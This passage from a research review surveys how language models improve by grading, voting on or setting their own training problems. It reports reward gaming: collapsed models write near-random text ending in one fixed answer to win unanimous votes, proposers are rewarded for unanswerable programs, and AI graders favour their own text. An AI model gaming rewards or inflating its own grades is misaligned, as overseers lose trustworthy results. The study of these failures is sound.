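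| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's Sudoku accuracy, to about 26%. The smaller models gained nothing, even though verifying a finished grid takes only twelve simple checks and a comparison with the given numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models cannot do even this easy verification because training data contains plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku.

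For trivia, they offer a different explanation. A model either learned the fact during training or did not, and it gains no new information by looking at its answer again.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Newer work complicates this explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They then asked each model either to supply an answer or to judge a proposed one. Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to supply them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to supply answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

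Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if two people proposed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

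These results are compatible with the trivia result, because Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model grade its own. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject, because it already rates them as plausible. Filtering also requires a right answer among the candidates, so a model that recognises a fact but almost never produces it gains little from grading its own attempts. It could still gain from grading candidates that someone else proposes.

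Changed facts are also a problem for self-grading. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training sentences, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new sentences contained nothing to indicate that the old answer was wrong. A self-grading loop would have no basis for filtering out the outdated answer if the model produced it.

### Why repeated rounds stop helping

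Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of answering, grading and training, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in larger models. With the "Correct" method, it was nearly gone after one round.

In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap could explain. The extra gain came from formatting. Before training, they sometimes wrote the right answer in a form the marking program did not recognise, and training fixed this. Comparing only accuracy before and after training would therefore overstate how much their mathematics improved.

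The models' answers also became less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. Suppose, for example, that a model solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these figures to 95% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 31% to 47.5%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 87% to zero. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

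A knockout tournament shows a similar decline within a single round of training. The model compares its answers in pairs, then compares the winners, and so on until one is left. Each stage generally raised accuracy by less than the stage before. Some answers reach the later stages because they are right and others because they contain the kind of error the model misses, so in later stages the model more often has to judge the errors it is worst at detecting.

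### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a loop that adds no information can still improve a model, because the model can already contain good answers that are hard to extract. They call a model sharpened if it reliably gives the answers that the original model would score highest. Their main example of a score is the original model's probability for the whole answer.

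A model writes one word at a time, so it can easily miss the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it starts with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A, it divides its probability equally among ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it writes one continuation 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. If the model always picks the most likely next step, it chooses A and ends up with one of the 6% answers. If it instead samples five answers from these probabilities and keeps the most probable one, it finds the 36% answer 89% of the time.

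Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of training this search into the model. The first samples many answers to each question, keeps the most probable and trains on those. The second uses reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the original probability as the reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best solution is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

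With β = 0.25, the exponent is 5, so two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%. The calculation is the same whether the more likely answer is right or wrong.

The number of samples needed depends on how often the original model produces its most probable answer, y*. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as the average of 1/π_old(y*) across questions. If y* has a probability of 50% on half the questions and 0.1% on the other half, the coefficient is 501. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement for some kinds of model, but its target is still the original model's most probable answer.

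In one set of experiments, choosing the most probable of up to 50 answers did better than taking one at random for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat picking the most likely word at each step. Short answers tend to be more probable because they contain fewer words, so the method sometimes selected answers that skipped the reasoning. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics as the number of samples rose.

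Training also improved accuracy. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gained about 19% relative to its original accuracy on a set of competition problems, but only about 2% on easier ones. Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and test that looked promising and reported the best version saved during training, so the results are evidence that sharpening can work but don't measure its average effect. They also found that the models almost always gave at least one right answer in 50 attempts, but guessing would usually have done the same on some of the tests, which had only two or four possible answers.

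Whether sharpening counts as improvement depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once gets a better answer without having to generate 50 attempts. This gain is real, in the same way that searching a fixed string can produce a real gain. But sharpening may hurt people who can generate and check thousands of attempts, because it makes rare correct answers rarer.

Sharpening also stops changing a model once it reliably gives the answers that were most probable before training. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the most probable answer stays the same after training. If the new model then scores its own answers, the next round favours that same answer again. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game as well as its network, while a sharpening loop has no source of information besides the model.

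### Self-rewarding language models

Probability is a narrow standard for an essay or a piece of advice. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University used written judgements instead, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their loop worked as follows:

1. They trained Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a few thousand instructions with answers written by people, and on examples of grading that agreed with human rankings.
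2. A separate model, which stayed the same throughout, wrote new instructions. The model being trained wrote four answers to each.
3. The model being trained then received a list of grading criteria and scored each of its answers from 0 to 5.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. If all the scores were equal, the researchers discarded the instruction.
5. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model, made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.
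6. The newly trained model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

Step 4 turns absolute scores into a comparison, so a pair scored 5 and 3 has the same effect as a pair scored 2 and 0.

On a public benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% after the first round of training to 20.4% after the third. The model also became a somewhat better judge, agreeing slightly more often with human rankings. But GPT-4 picked the benchmark's winners, and such judges tend to favor longer answers, while the model's answers had become much longer. The training still relied on people, who wrote the first examples and ranked the answers used to teach grading.

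### When a model favours its own work

Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Davidson and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which models preferred answers from stronger models to their own.

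This bias matters most when a model judges its own answers against those of other models. In a self-grading loop, all the candidates come from the same model, so adding two points to every score doesn't change the ranking. The bias does harm when the grader adds more points to wrong answers than to right ones, or when scores reach the top of the scale. If two answers deserve 6 and 9 out of 10 but the grader adds four points to each, both get 10 and the difference disappears. Song and colleagues found that 10 out of 10 was the most common score for every model they checked.

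Lenient grading can almost eliminate the gap. In the earlier example, a grader that accepts all the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones would raise accuracy from 40% to only 43%.

One explanation for the bias is familiarity. Koki Wataoka and colleagues reported in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that models gave higher ratings than people did to text the models could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. If familiarity is the main cause, a model's written verdict may resemble the probability score used in sharpening more than it appears to. The model may also overrate its own typical mistakes, since those are predictable to it too.

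### Correction without feedback

A model can also use its judgement to revise one answer instead of choosing among many. It writes a draft, criticises it and writes a new version. Revision is riskier than filtering because it can spoil a correct draft. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, b the share of right drafts that the revision breaks, and c the share of wrong drafts that it repairs. Accuracy rises only if

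(1 − p) × c > p × b.

If a model that is right 90% of the time changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, this lowers its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. It has to correct 45% of its wrong answers to make up for that.

An influential 2023 paper by Jie Huang and others, described in Chen and colleagues' survey, found that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Later work covered in the survey narrows this finding. Unaided revision seems to help somewhat when the model rechecks explicit requirements, such as format or word count. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for faithfulness to the original. The revised text also moved closer to what the revising model would have written anyway.

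*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) followed revision for longer, with three small commercial models each revising answers ten times on tasks in arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. DeVilling measured the change between successive drafts by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one draft into the next, adjusted for length. This change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The decline ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Claude 3 Haiku.

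Accuracy on the arithmetic and programming tasks stayed level or fell slightly, which suggests that revision failed. The fall in edit distance doesn't show this, because a writer who is nearly finished also makes smaller and smaller changes. The models were told to improve the answer without adding new information, which may have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

In half of the runs, DeVilling added one outside check at the third round, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact. The amount of change then rose by 28%. DeVilling interprets this as a recovery from stagnation, but gives no accuracy figures for these runs. Any new text in the prompt might have made the model rewrite more, so the experiment doesn't show that the check led to better answers. The study is also small, and DeVilling, its only author, tested none of the leading models of the time.

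### Training the checker

These failures might mean that self-grading is hopeless, or only that nobody had trained the models to do it well. Several teams have tested the second possibility since 2025. They got much better results, but all of them used outside information during training.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model can often find the flaw in a solution if it has a correct solution to compare it with. They use this to train a checker:

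1. A model attempts a problem.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees the attempt and a reference solution, and explains what is wrong.
3. A second copy, the student, sees only the attempt. Training brings its feedback closer to what the teacher would have written.
4. The student also earns a reward when its verdict of right or wrong matches the known answer.

After training, the checker works without reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the answers, succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts on the "Hard" set and in none of its 32 attempts at each problem on the "Hardest" set. After up to 20 rounds of revision with the trained checker's feedback, it solved 27.4% of the first set and 5.5% of the second. With an untrained checker, it solved 20.6% of the first. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, solved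 17.8% and 2.7% without a checker. On the hardest questions in a science benchmark, the trained checker raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, while an untrained one raised it only to 2.1%.

The untrained checker's scores kept rising from round to round after accuracy had stopped improving. Training it only to give correct verdicts helped little, because a label of "wrong" does not show where the mistake is. To separate the effect of comments from that of verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts and varied the comments. On the "Hard" set, the untrained checker's comments added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the answer seemed incorrect, and the trained checker's comments added another 3.2.

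The trained checker can also help train the model that writes the answers. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it on problems where it could revise its work after feedback. Its first-attempt accuracy on the "Hard" set rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of further ordinary training brought no gain.

They then removed the reference solutions and let the model check itself during this training. Across both sets, first-attempt accuracy still rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained checker. This is the strongest result here for self-checking, but the loop still had an external signal, because the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one. The model's own feedback helped it look for answers but did not determine which ones training reinforced.

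*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models only to judge their own answers, with no reward for solving problems. A program compares each answer with the answer key. The model then sees the question and its answer, and earns a reward if its judgment matches the program's. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because otherwise a weak model could score well by calling every answer wrong.

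Across six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained to judge solved about as many as models trained to solve:

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The largest of the models trained to judge used about a quarter as many words and symbols per answer. Transfer from solving to judging was weaker. Training to solve left the smallest model's score on judging another model's solutions almost unchanged, at 46%, and lowered the middle model's score from 60% to 55%. But it raised the largest model's score from 64% to 69%, about as much as training to judge did, so the claim that learning to solve does not improve judging may not hold for larger models.

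A final answer is easy to compare with a key, but a mathematical proof can reach the right conclusion through invalid steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO, trains a model to write proofs and assess them. Human experts first scored a collection of proofs, and a verifier learned to predict their scores and list the errors. Because a verifier can give the right score while citing errors that don't exist, a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to check whether the listed errors were real. Training then rewarded the proof-writing model for good proofs and for assessing them accurately. In the last rounds, agreement among many runs of the verifier and meta-verifier determined the scores for new proofs, replacing human scoring.

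Wu and Raghunathan also tried adding a meta-verifier to their own system and found little benefit. They used GPT-5.2 because they did not have DeepSeek's model, so this was not a direct test of DeepSeek's method. Their system also needs problems with known solutions as its source of outside information, while DeepSeek's needed experts who could recognise a bad proof. Once the experts stop providing scores, DeepSeek's verifier applies what it learned from those scores to proofs the experts never saw, and any error it shares with the meta-verifier passes into the training data.

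## Agreement, confidence and self-set problems as rewards

A model can answer the same question many times and use its most common final answer in place of an answer key. This produces a reward without requiring the model to grade anything, but it relies on right answers agreeing with each other while wrong answers vary.

### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers. For each question:

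1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. In a sample of 32 of the solutions, each earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO, which reinforces solutions that score above their group's average, updates the model.
5. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

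The gains in mathematics were large. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, MATH-500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

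On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to the accuracy it reached when it trained on the true answers to the same questions.

### When agreement raises accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote among five solutions picks the right answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 95% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same votes pick the wrong answer 68% and about 95% of the time.

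*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority voting. The first is sampling error, which shrinks exponentially as the number of solutions grows. The second is a model that usually gives the wrong answer, which more solutions can't correct. Without outside information, the votes don't show whether the majority answer is right.

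He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what training does with these labels. They use a standard objective, which rewards matches and imposes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If p is the probability of the most common answer, the best solution is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β at about 1.44, the odds double:

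| Round | Right answer starts at 60% | Right answer starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

A real update moves in the same direction but covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common answer approaches 1, as long as it stays the most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof for the answer most probable at the start, whether or not it is right.

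The effect on average accuracy follows from this. If every question ends at 0% or 100%, the final average is simply the share of questions on which the right answer started above 50%. With n questions and starting accuracies p_i, the change is

(1/n) × [sum of (1 − p_i) where p_i > ½, minus sum of p_i where p_i < ½].

The first sum counts the wrong answers that training removes, and the second counts the right answers that it removes. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 60 questions and 40% accurate on another 40. If training takes the first group to 100% and the second to 0%, average accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, even though the majority was right on most questions. If the model had started at 60% on the first group and 10% on the second, the same training would raise its average from 40% to 60%. Training on votes helps most when the majority is narrowly right, because there are many wrong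 answers to remove, or overwhelmingly wrong, because there are few right answers to lose.

Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, which makes the condition easier to meet. A right answer that appears 20% of the time wins the vote if each wrong answer appears less often. GPQA offers only four options per question, so wrong answers are split among at most three options, which may be one reason the gains there were small.

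Zuo and colleagues point to another benefit of scattered errors. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. If the label is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer still correctly earns 0. But training can reinforce wrong answers even when most rewards are correct. Suppose 16 of 100 solutions share one wrong answer, 10 are right, and the other 74 have scattered wrong answers. The vote gives the correct reward to the 74, but training reinforces only the 16 and makes the 10 right solutions less likely, along with the 74.

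Zuo and colleagues found that, after training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored more than 20 points above its initial majority vote on a set of competition problems. If training on one question didn't affect the others, accuracy could never exceed that of the first vote. The majority answer to some questions must therefore have changed, presumably because the model uses the same weights to answer all of them.

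The improvement that carries over between questions may not be in mathematical skill. Before training, the same small model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than difficulty was lowering its accuracy. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training reduced the average to 624. The limit had probably cut off many of the earlier solutions, so part of the gain may come from finishing within it.

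### Collapse under longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained on votes for longer and tested the model on problems outside the training set. Every run used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 solutions to each of 16 questions per step. They compared voted labels with true answers on three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and the DAPO collection of 17,398 problems, which is harder than MATH.

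At first, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers. At its best, the model trained on votes was roughly twice as accurate as before training, and on MATH and AIME it matched the peak of the model trained on true answers. On DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

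The reward jumped to near its maximum as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. If every solution ends in the same number, every vote is unanimous and every solution earns the maximum reward. The two-answer calculation doesn't cover this outcome because it treats each question separately. A real model can learn one answer for everything more easily than a consistent answer to each problem. Unanimous groups also produce no further update, so training does almost nothing to correct the behavior.

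Training on a small test set, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, avoided the collapse. The model settled on one answer per problem and then stopped changing. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that large training sets are more likely to cause collapse because new questions keep pushing the model to make its answers agree.

They also tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop.
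- **Freezing the labels.** The original model voted once on every question, and those labels never changed. Training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the third of the problems with the strongest agreement delayed the collapse and did about as well as true answers did on the full set.

Zuo and colleagues attribute their gains partly to the votes improving as the model does, which they argue lets the loop sustain itself. The second remedy casts doubt on this explanation, because updating the votes brought little benefit in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment and made training less stable. The third remedy fits the calculation above, since the right answer is more likely to hold the majority on easy problems. These problems can be chosen by agreement, without an answer key.

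To find settings that would prevent the collapse, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems and varied the batch size, the number of solutions, the randomness of sampling and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports lasting gains from majority votes only for a model specialised in mathematics. Another model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. These results don't conflict with the gains that Zuo and colleagues found in general models such as Llama, because those gains came from limited training on small test sets.

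### Confidence as the reward

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. Confidence can be calculated for any text, from the probabilities that the model assigns as it writes. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the external score in GRPO with a measure called self-certainty. At each step, the model assigns a probability p(j) to every token j in its vocabulary of V tokens. The measure compares these probabilities with a uniform distribution,

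D = −(1/V) × sum over j of log(V × p(j)),

and averages D over the whole solution. If there were only two tokens, an even split would give D = 0, and a 90–10 split would give about 0.51. Other methods reward low entropy, a related measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, or the probability of the solution as a whole.

None of these quantities depends on whether the answer is right. If a model is more confident in a familiar mistake than in the right answer, the mistake gets the higher reward. For a given question, accuracy initially rises only if the model is more confident in its right solutions than in its wrong ones. Being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones isn't enough, because GRPO compares each solution only with other solutions to the same question.

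He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding solutions whose tokens were more probable on average. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

They then trained the model on six problems for which its most confident solution was usually wrong. Afterwards it solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong, which shows that training on confident mistakes can still help on other problems. But the same two problems had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were probably unusually easy to correct.

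Over longer training, each reward failed differently. The probability of a whole solution favors short text, as it did in the sharpening experiments. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 35%, while 100 tokens have one of 0.003%. Models trained on this reward gave very short answers. Average entropy has the opposite flaw, and models trained on it lowered the average by repeating phrases whose continuation was obvious. Self-certainty and majority votes degraded more slowly, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that self-certainty eventually led to collapse in every setting it tested.

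Confidence may be more useful as a supplement to majority votes. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) adds a small bonus or penalty to rank the solutions that agree with the majority. The adjustment is too small to place a solution that disagrees above one that agrees. With Qwen3-1.7B and 30 competition problems, ranking by self-certainty or by a measure of how entropy varies over the solution raised average accuracy on four tests by about two points over votes alone.

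When a group is unanimous, voting gives every solution the same reward, so only the bonus distinguishes them. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so even a small bonus can affect training as much as a large one would. The method therefore provides a training signal where voting provides none, but that signal still comes from the model.

### Rewards from a coin toss

An early rise in accuracy is weak evidence that votes or confidence taught the model something, because random rewards can also produce one. Shao and others (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen models also gained from rewards for format alone and from rewards for wrong answers.

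If rewards are random, right and wrong solutions both have an expected advantage of zero, so the average update should be zero. Researchers have proposed several reasons why accuracy rose anyway.

One explanation is clipping, a common rule that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. If a token has a probability of 0.9, the rule blocks further pushes below 0.72, but its upper limit of 1.08 has no effect because no probability exceeds 1. Random pushes can therefore raise likely tokens more freely than they lower them. On this account, training strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.

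Contamination is another possibility. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. Many of the problems were probably in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards make the model recall memorized answers instead of reasoning. This would explain why most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, and why only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

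Other work disputes both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* describes work that found clipping's effect too weak to explain the gains and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's outputs. Its training problems appear in none of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't rule out recall, because contamination of the test problems matters most.

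*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a more extreme experiment, in which the training prompts contained random tokens instead of problems and coin tosses decided the rewards. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the random tokens, one version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. An earlier stage of OLMo-2 changed less under the same training, so the effect also depends on the state of the model. The training taught no mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability, and the prompt was enough to bring it out.

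The cause is still disputed, but higher accuracy under an internal reward shows only that training improved the model, not that the reward carried information about which answers were right. To show that, researchers need to repeat the training with random rewards and test both models on problems they cannot have seen. In the original comparison, true rewards raised accuracy by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and only that part of the gain required knowing the answers.

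This weakens the early results in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which come entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewards based on votes may have initially matched rewards based on true answers because both reinforced behaviors the model already had. The later divergence is better evidence that the content of a reward matters, since true answers kept improving the model after votes had begun to degrade it.

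### Models that set their own problems

Rewards based on votes or confidence don't require an answer key, but someone still has to supply the questions. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, a proposer generates the questions and a solver attempts them. The two systems differ mainly in where the answers come from.

Absolute Zero uses short computer programs. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GeoX*, apply the same kind of loop to satellite images and set it out step by step:

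1. The proposer writes a program p and an input a.
2. A computer runs the program and records the output o. If the program crashes or behaves unpredictably, the system discards it.
3. The system hides one of the three parts. The solver predicts the output, finds an input that produces the output, or writes a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. The computer checks the solver's answer by running the program.
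5. Training rewards both roles, which a single model plays with different prompts.

The model therefore chooses the questions, and the computer determines the answers. If the solver's average score on a problem is s, the proposer in GeoX earns

1 − s if s is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

This reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still solve, although Ahn and colleagues write that it is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts marked right or wrong, a problem solved once earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved every time earns nothing. According to He and colleagues, R-Zero's proposer does earn the most when the solver's confidence is about 50%, and it loses reward for repeating itself.

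Problems of medium difficulty suit GRPO, because its updates are largest when a group of answers is evenly split between right and wrong. As the solver improves, the proposer stops being rewarded for old problems and has to find harder ones.

In GeoX, self-play raised average accuracy by 5.5 points for LLaVA and by 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger model. More than half of LLaVA's gain came from a single task, estimating areas, where accuracy rose from 2.7% to 40.3%. On two of the three benchmarks, Qwen beat specialist models trained on millions of human-made examples both before and after self-play.

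R-Zero has no computer to provide the answers, so it uses the solver's majority vote as the label. But the proposer looks for problems on which the solver is split, and the vote is least reliable on those problems. If the solver's confidence is perfectly calibrated, an answer it gives half the time is right half the time. So if every problem meets the proposer's target exactly, with half the votes going to the majority answer, half of the labels are wrong.

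Labels should therefore be most accurate in the first rounds, while many of the problems are still easy, and get worse as the proposer learns to find the solver's limits. Running a program avoids this decline because its output is as reliable for hard problems as for easy ones. He et al. observed a similar decline on a fixed set of problems, where rewards based on votes became less accurate over long training even as the model's answers agreed more with each other.

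### Filtering problems and rewarding answers

Absolute Zero runs programs both to get the right answers and to remove problems that have none. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two uses. Its filter admits a program to the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, every response that the system can parse enters the pool.

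The rewards were varied independently of the filter. Each of the solver's 16 answers earned a reward either for matching the true output or in proportion to how many of the answers agreed with it. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to predict the outputs of Python programs. A second version of the experiment used a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program has exactly one output.

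| Filter | Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
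| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, every run with the filter succeeded and every run without it collapsed, whatever the reward. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Results in the small language limit that conclusion, because the solver there stayed near its starting accuracy without a filter as long as its reward used true outputs. With only 150 test problems per run, sampling error alone is about four points, so the gains with the filter in the small language are uncertain, but the two collapses are too large to be chance.

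To track the collapse, Pu and colleagues subtract the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. If the answers agree 90% of the time and 70% of them are right, the gap is 0.2. A gap of 1 means complete agreement on wrong answers. On Python, the gap reached almost 1 within about 200 steps in both unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, but stayed near zero with the filter on. Ambiguous problems earned the highest rewards because the solver's answers agreed most easily on them, so low rewards did not phase bad problems out of training.

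The unfiltered runs with true outputs must have failed for a different reason. Some programs print a collection in an order that changes from run to run, so the recorded output is only one of several valid ones, and the reward becomes arbitrary. This may not fully explain the fall from 14% to below 1%. Pu and colleagues' proposer gets the highest reward for problems that the solver never gets right, whereas GeoX gives no reward for these. Without a filter, their proposer is therefore rewarded for writing unanswerable programs.

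When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the failed programs through the filter, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although accuracy barely moved. Accuracy was still 65% with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak. The average over several kinds of test problem stayed close to its starting value, so this collapse wasn't visible in it. In another run, a 5% leak that began only after 150 steps lowered accuracy to 48% by step 500, compared with 69% for the strict filter. The same leak did much less damage when it was present from the start, so either the timing matters or results vary considerably between runs.

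Pu and colleagues also report that, with the filter off and agreement as the solver's reward, a proposer that used true outputs sped up the collapse. They suggest that its cleaner problems made it easier for the solver to reach agreement. On Python, the runs with and without true outputs both ended near zero and differed only in speed. In the small language, the solver ended at 38% with the proposer that used true outputs and 18% with the other, so the effect may not be general.

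The filter certainly supplies outside information, so the filtered loop is not closed even when both rewards come from the model. But the filter shows only that a problem has a definite answer, not what the answer is. In the run that used the proposer's own claims and the solver's agreement as rewards, neither reward depended on the true output, yet Python accuracy rose from 14% to 67%. The direction of that improvement came from the model, whose right answers must have been common enough to attract agreement, while the filter removed the problems on which agreement had nothing to do with being right.

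The filter also doesn't supply new problems. Late in the filtered run that rewarded agreement, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool. The filtered run with true outputs stopped improving after about 440 steps, when the solver had exhausted the stored problems. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

It is unclear how much the agreement reward taught the solver, because none of the seven configurations combined the filter with random rewards. If random rewards on well-formed problems also raised accuracy to around 67%, neither the filter nor the votes could be credited with teaching the model to predict outputs.

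## Human comparisons and the reward models learned from them

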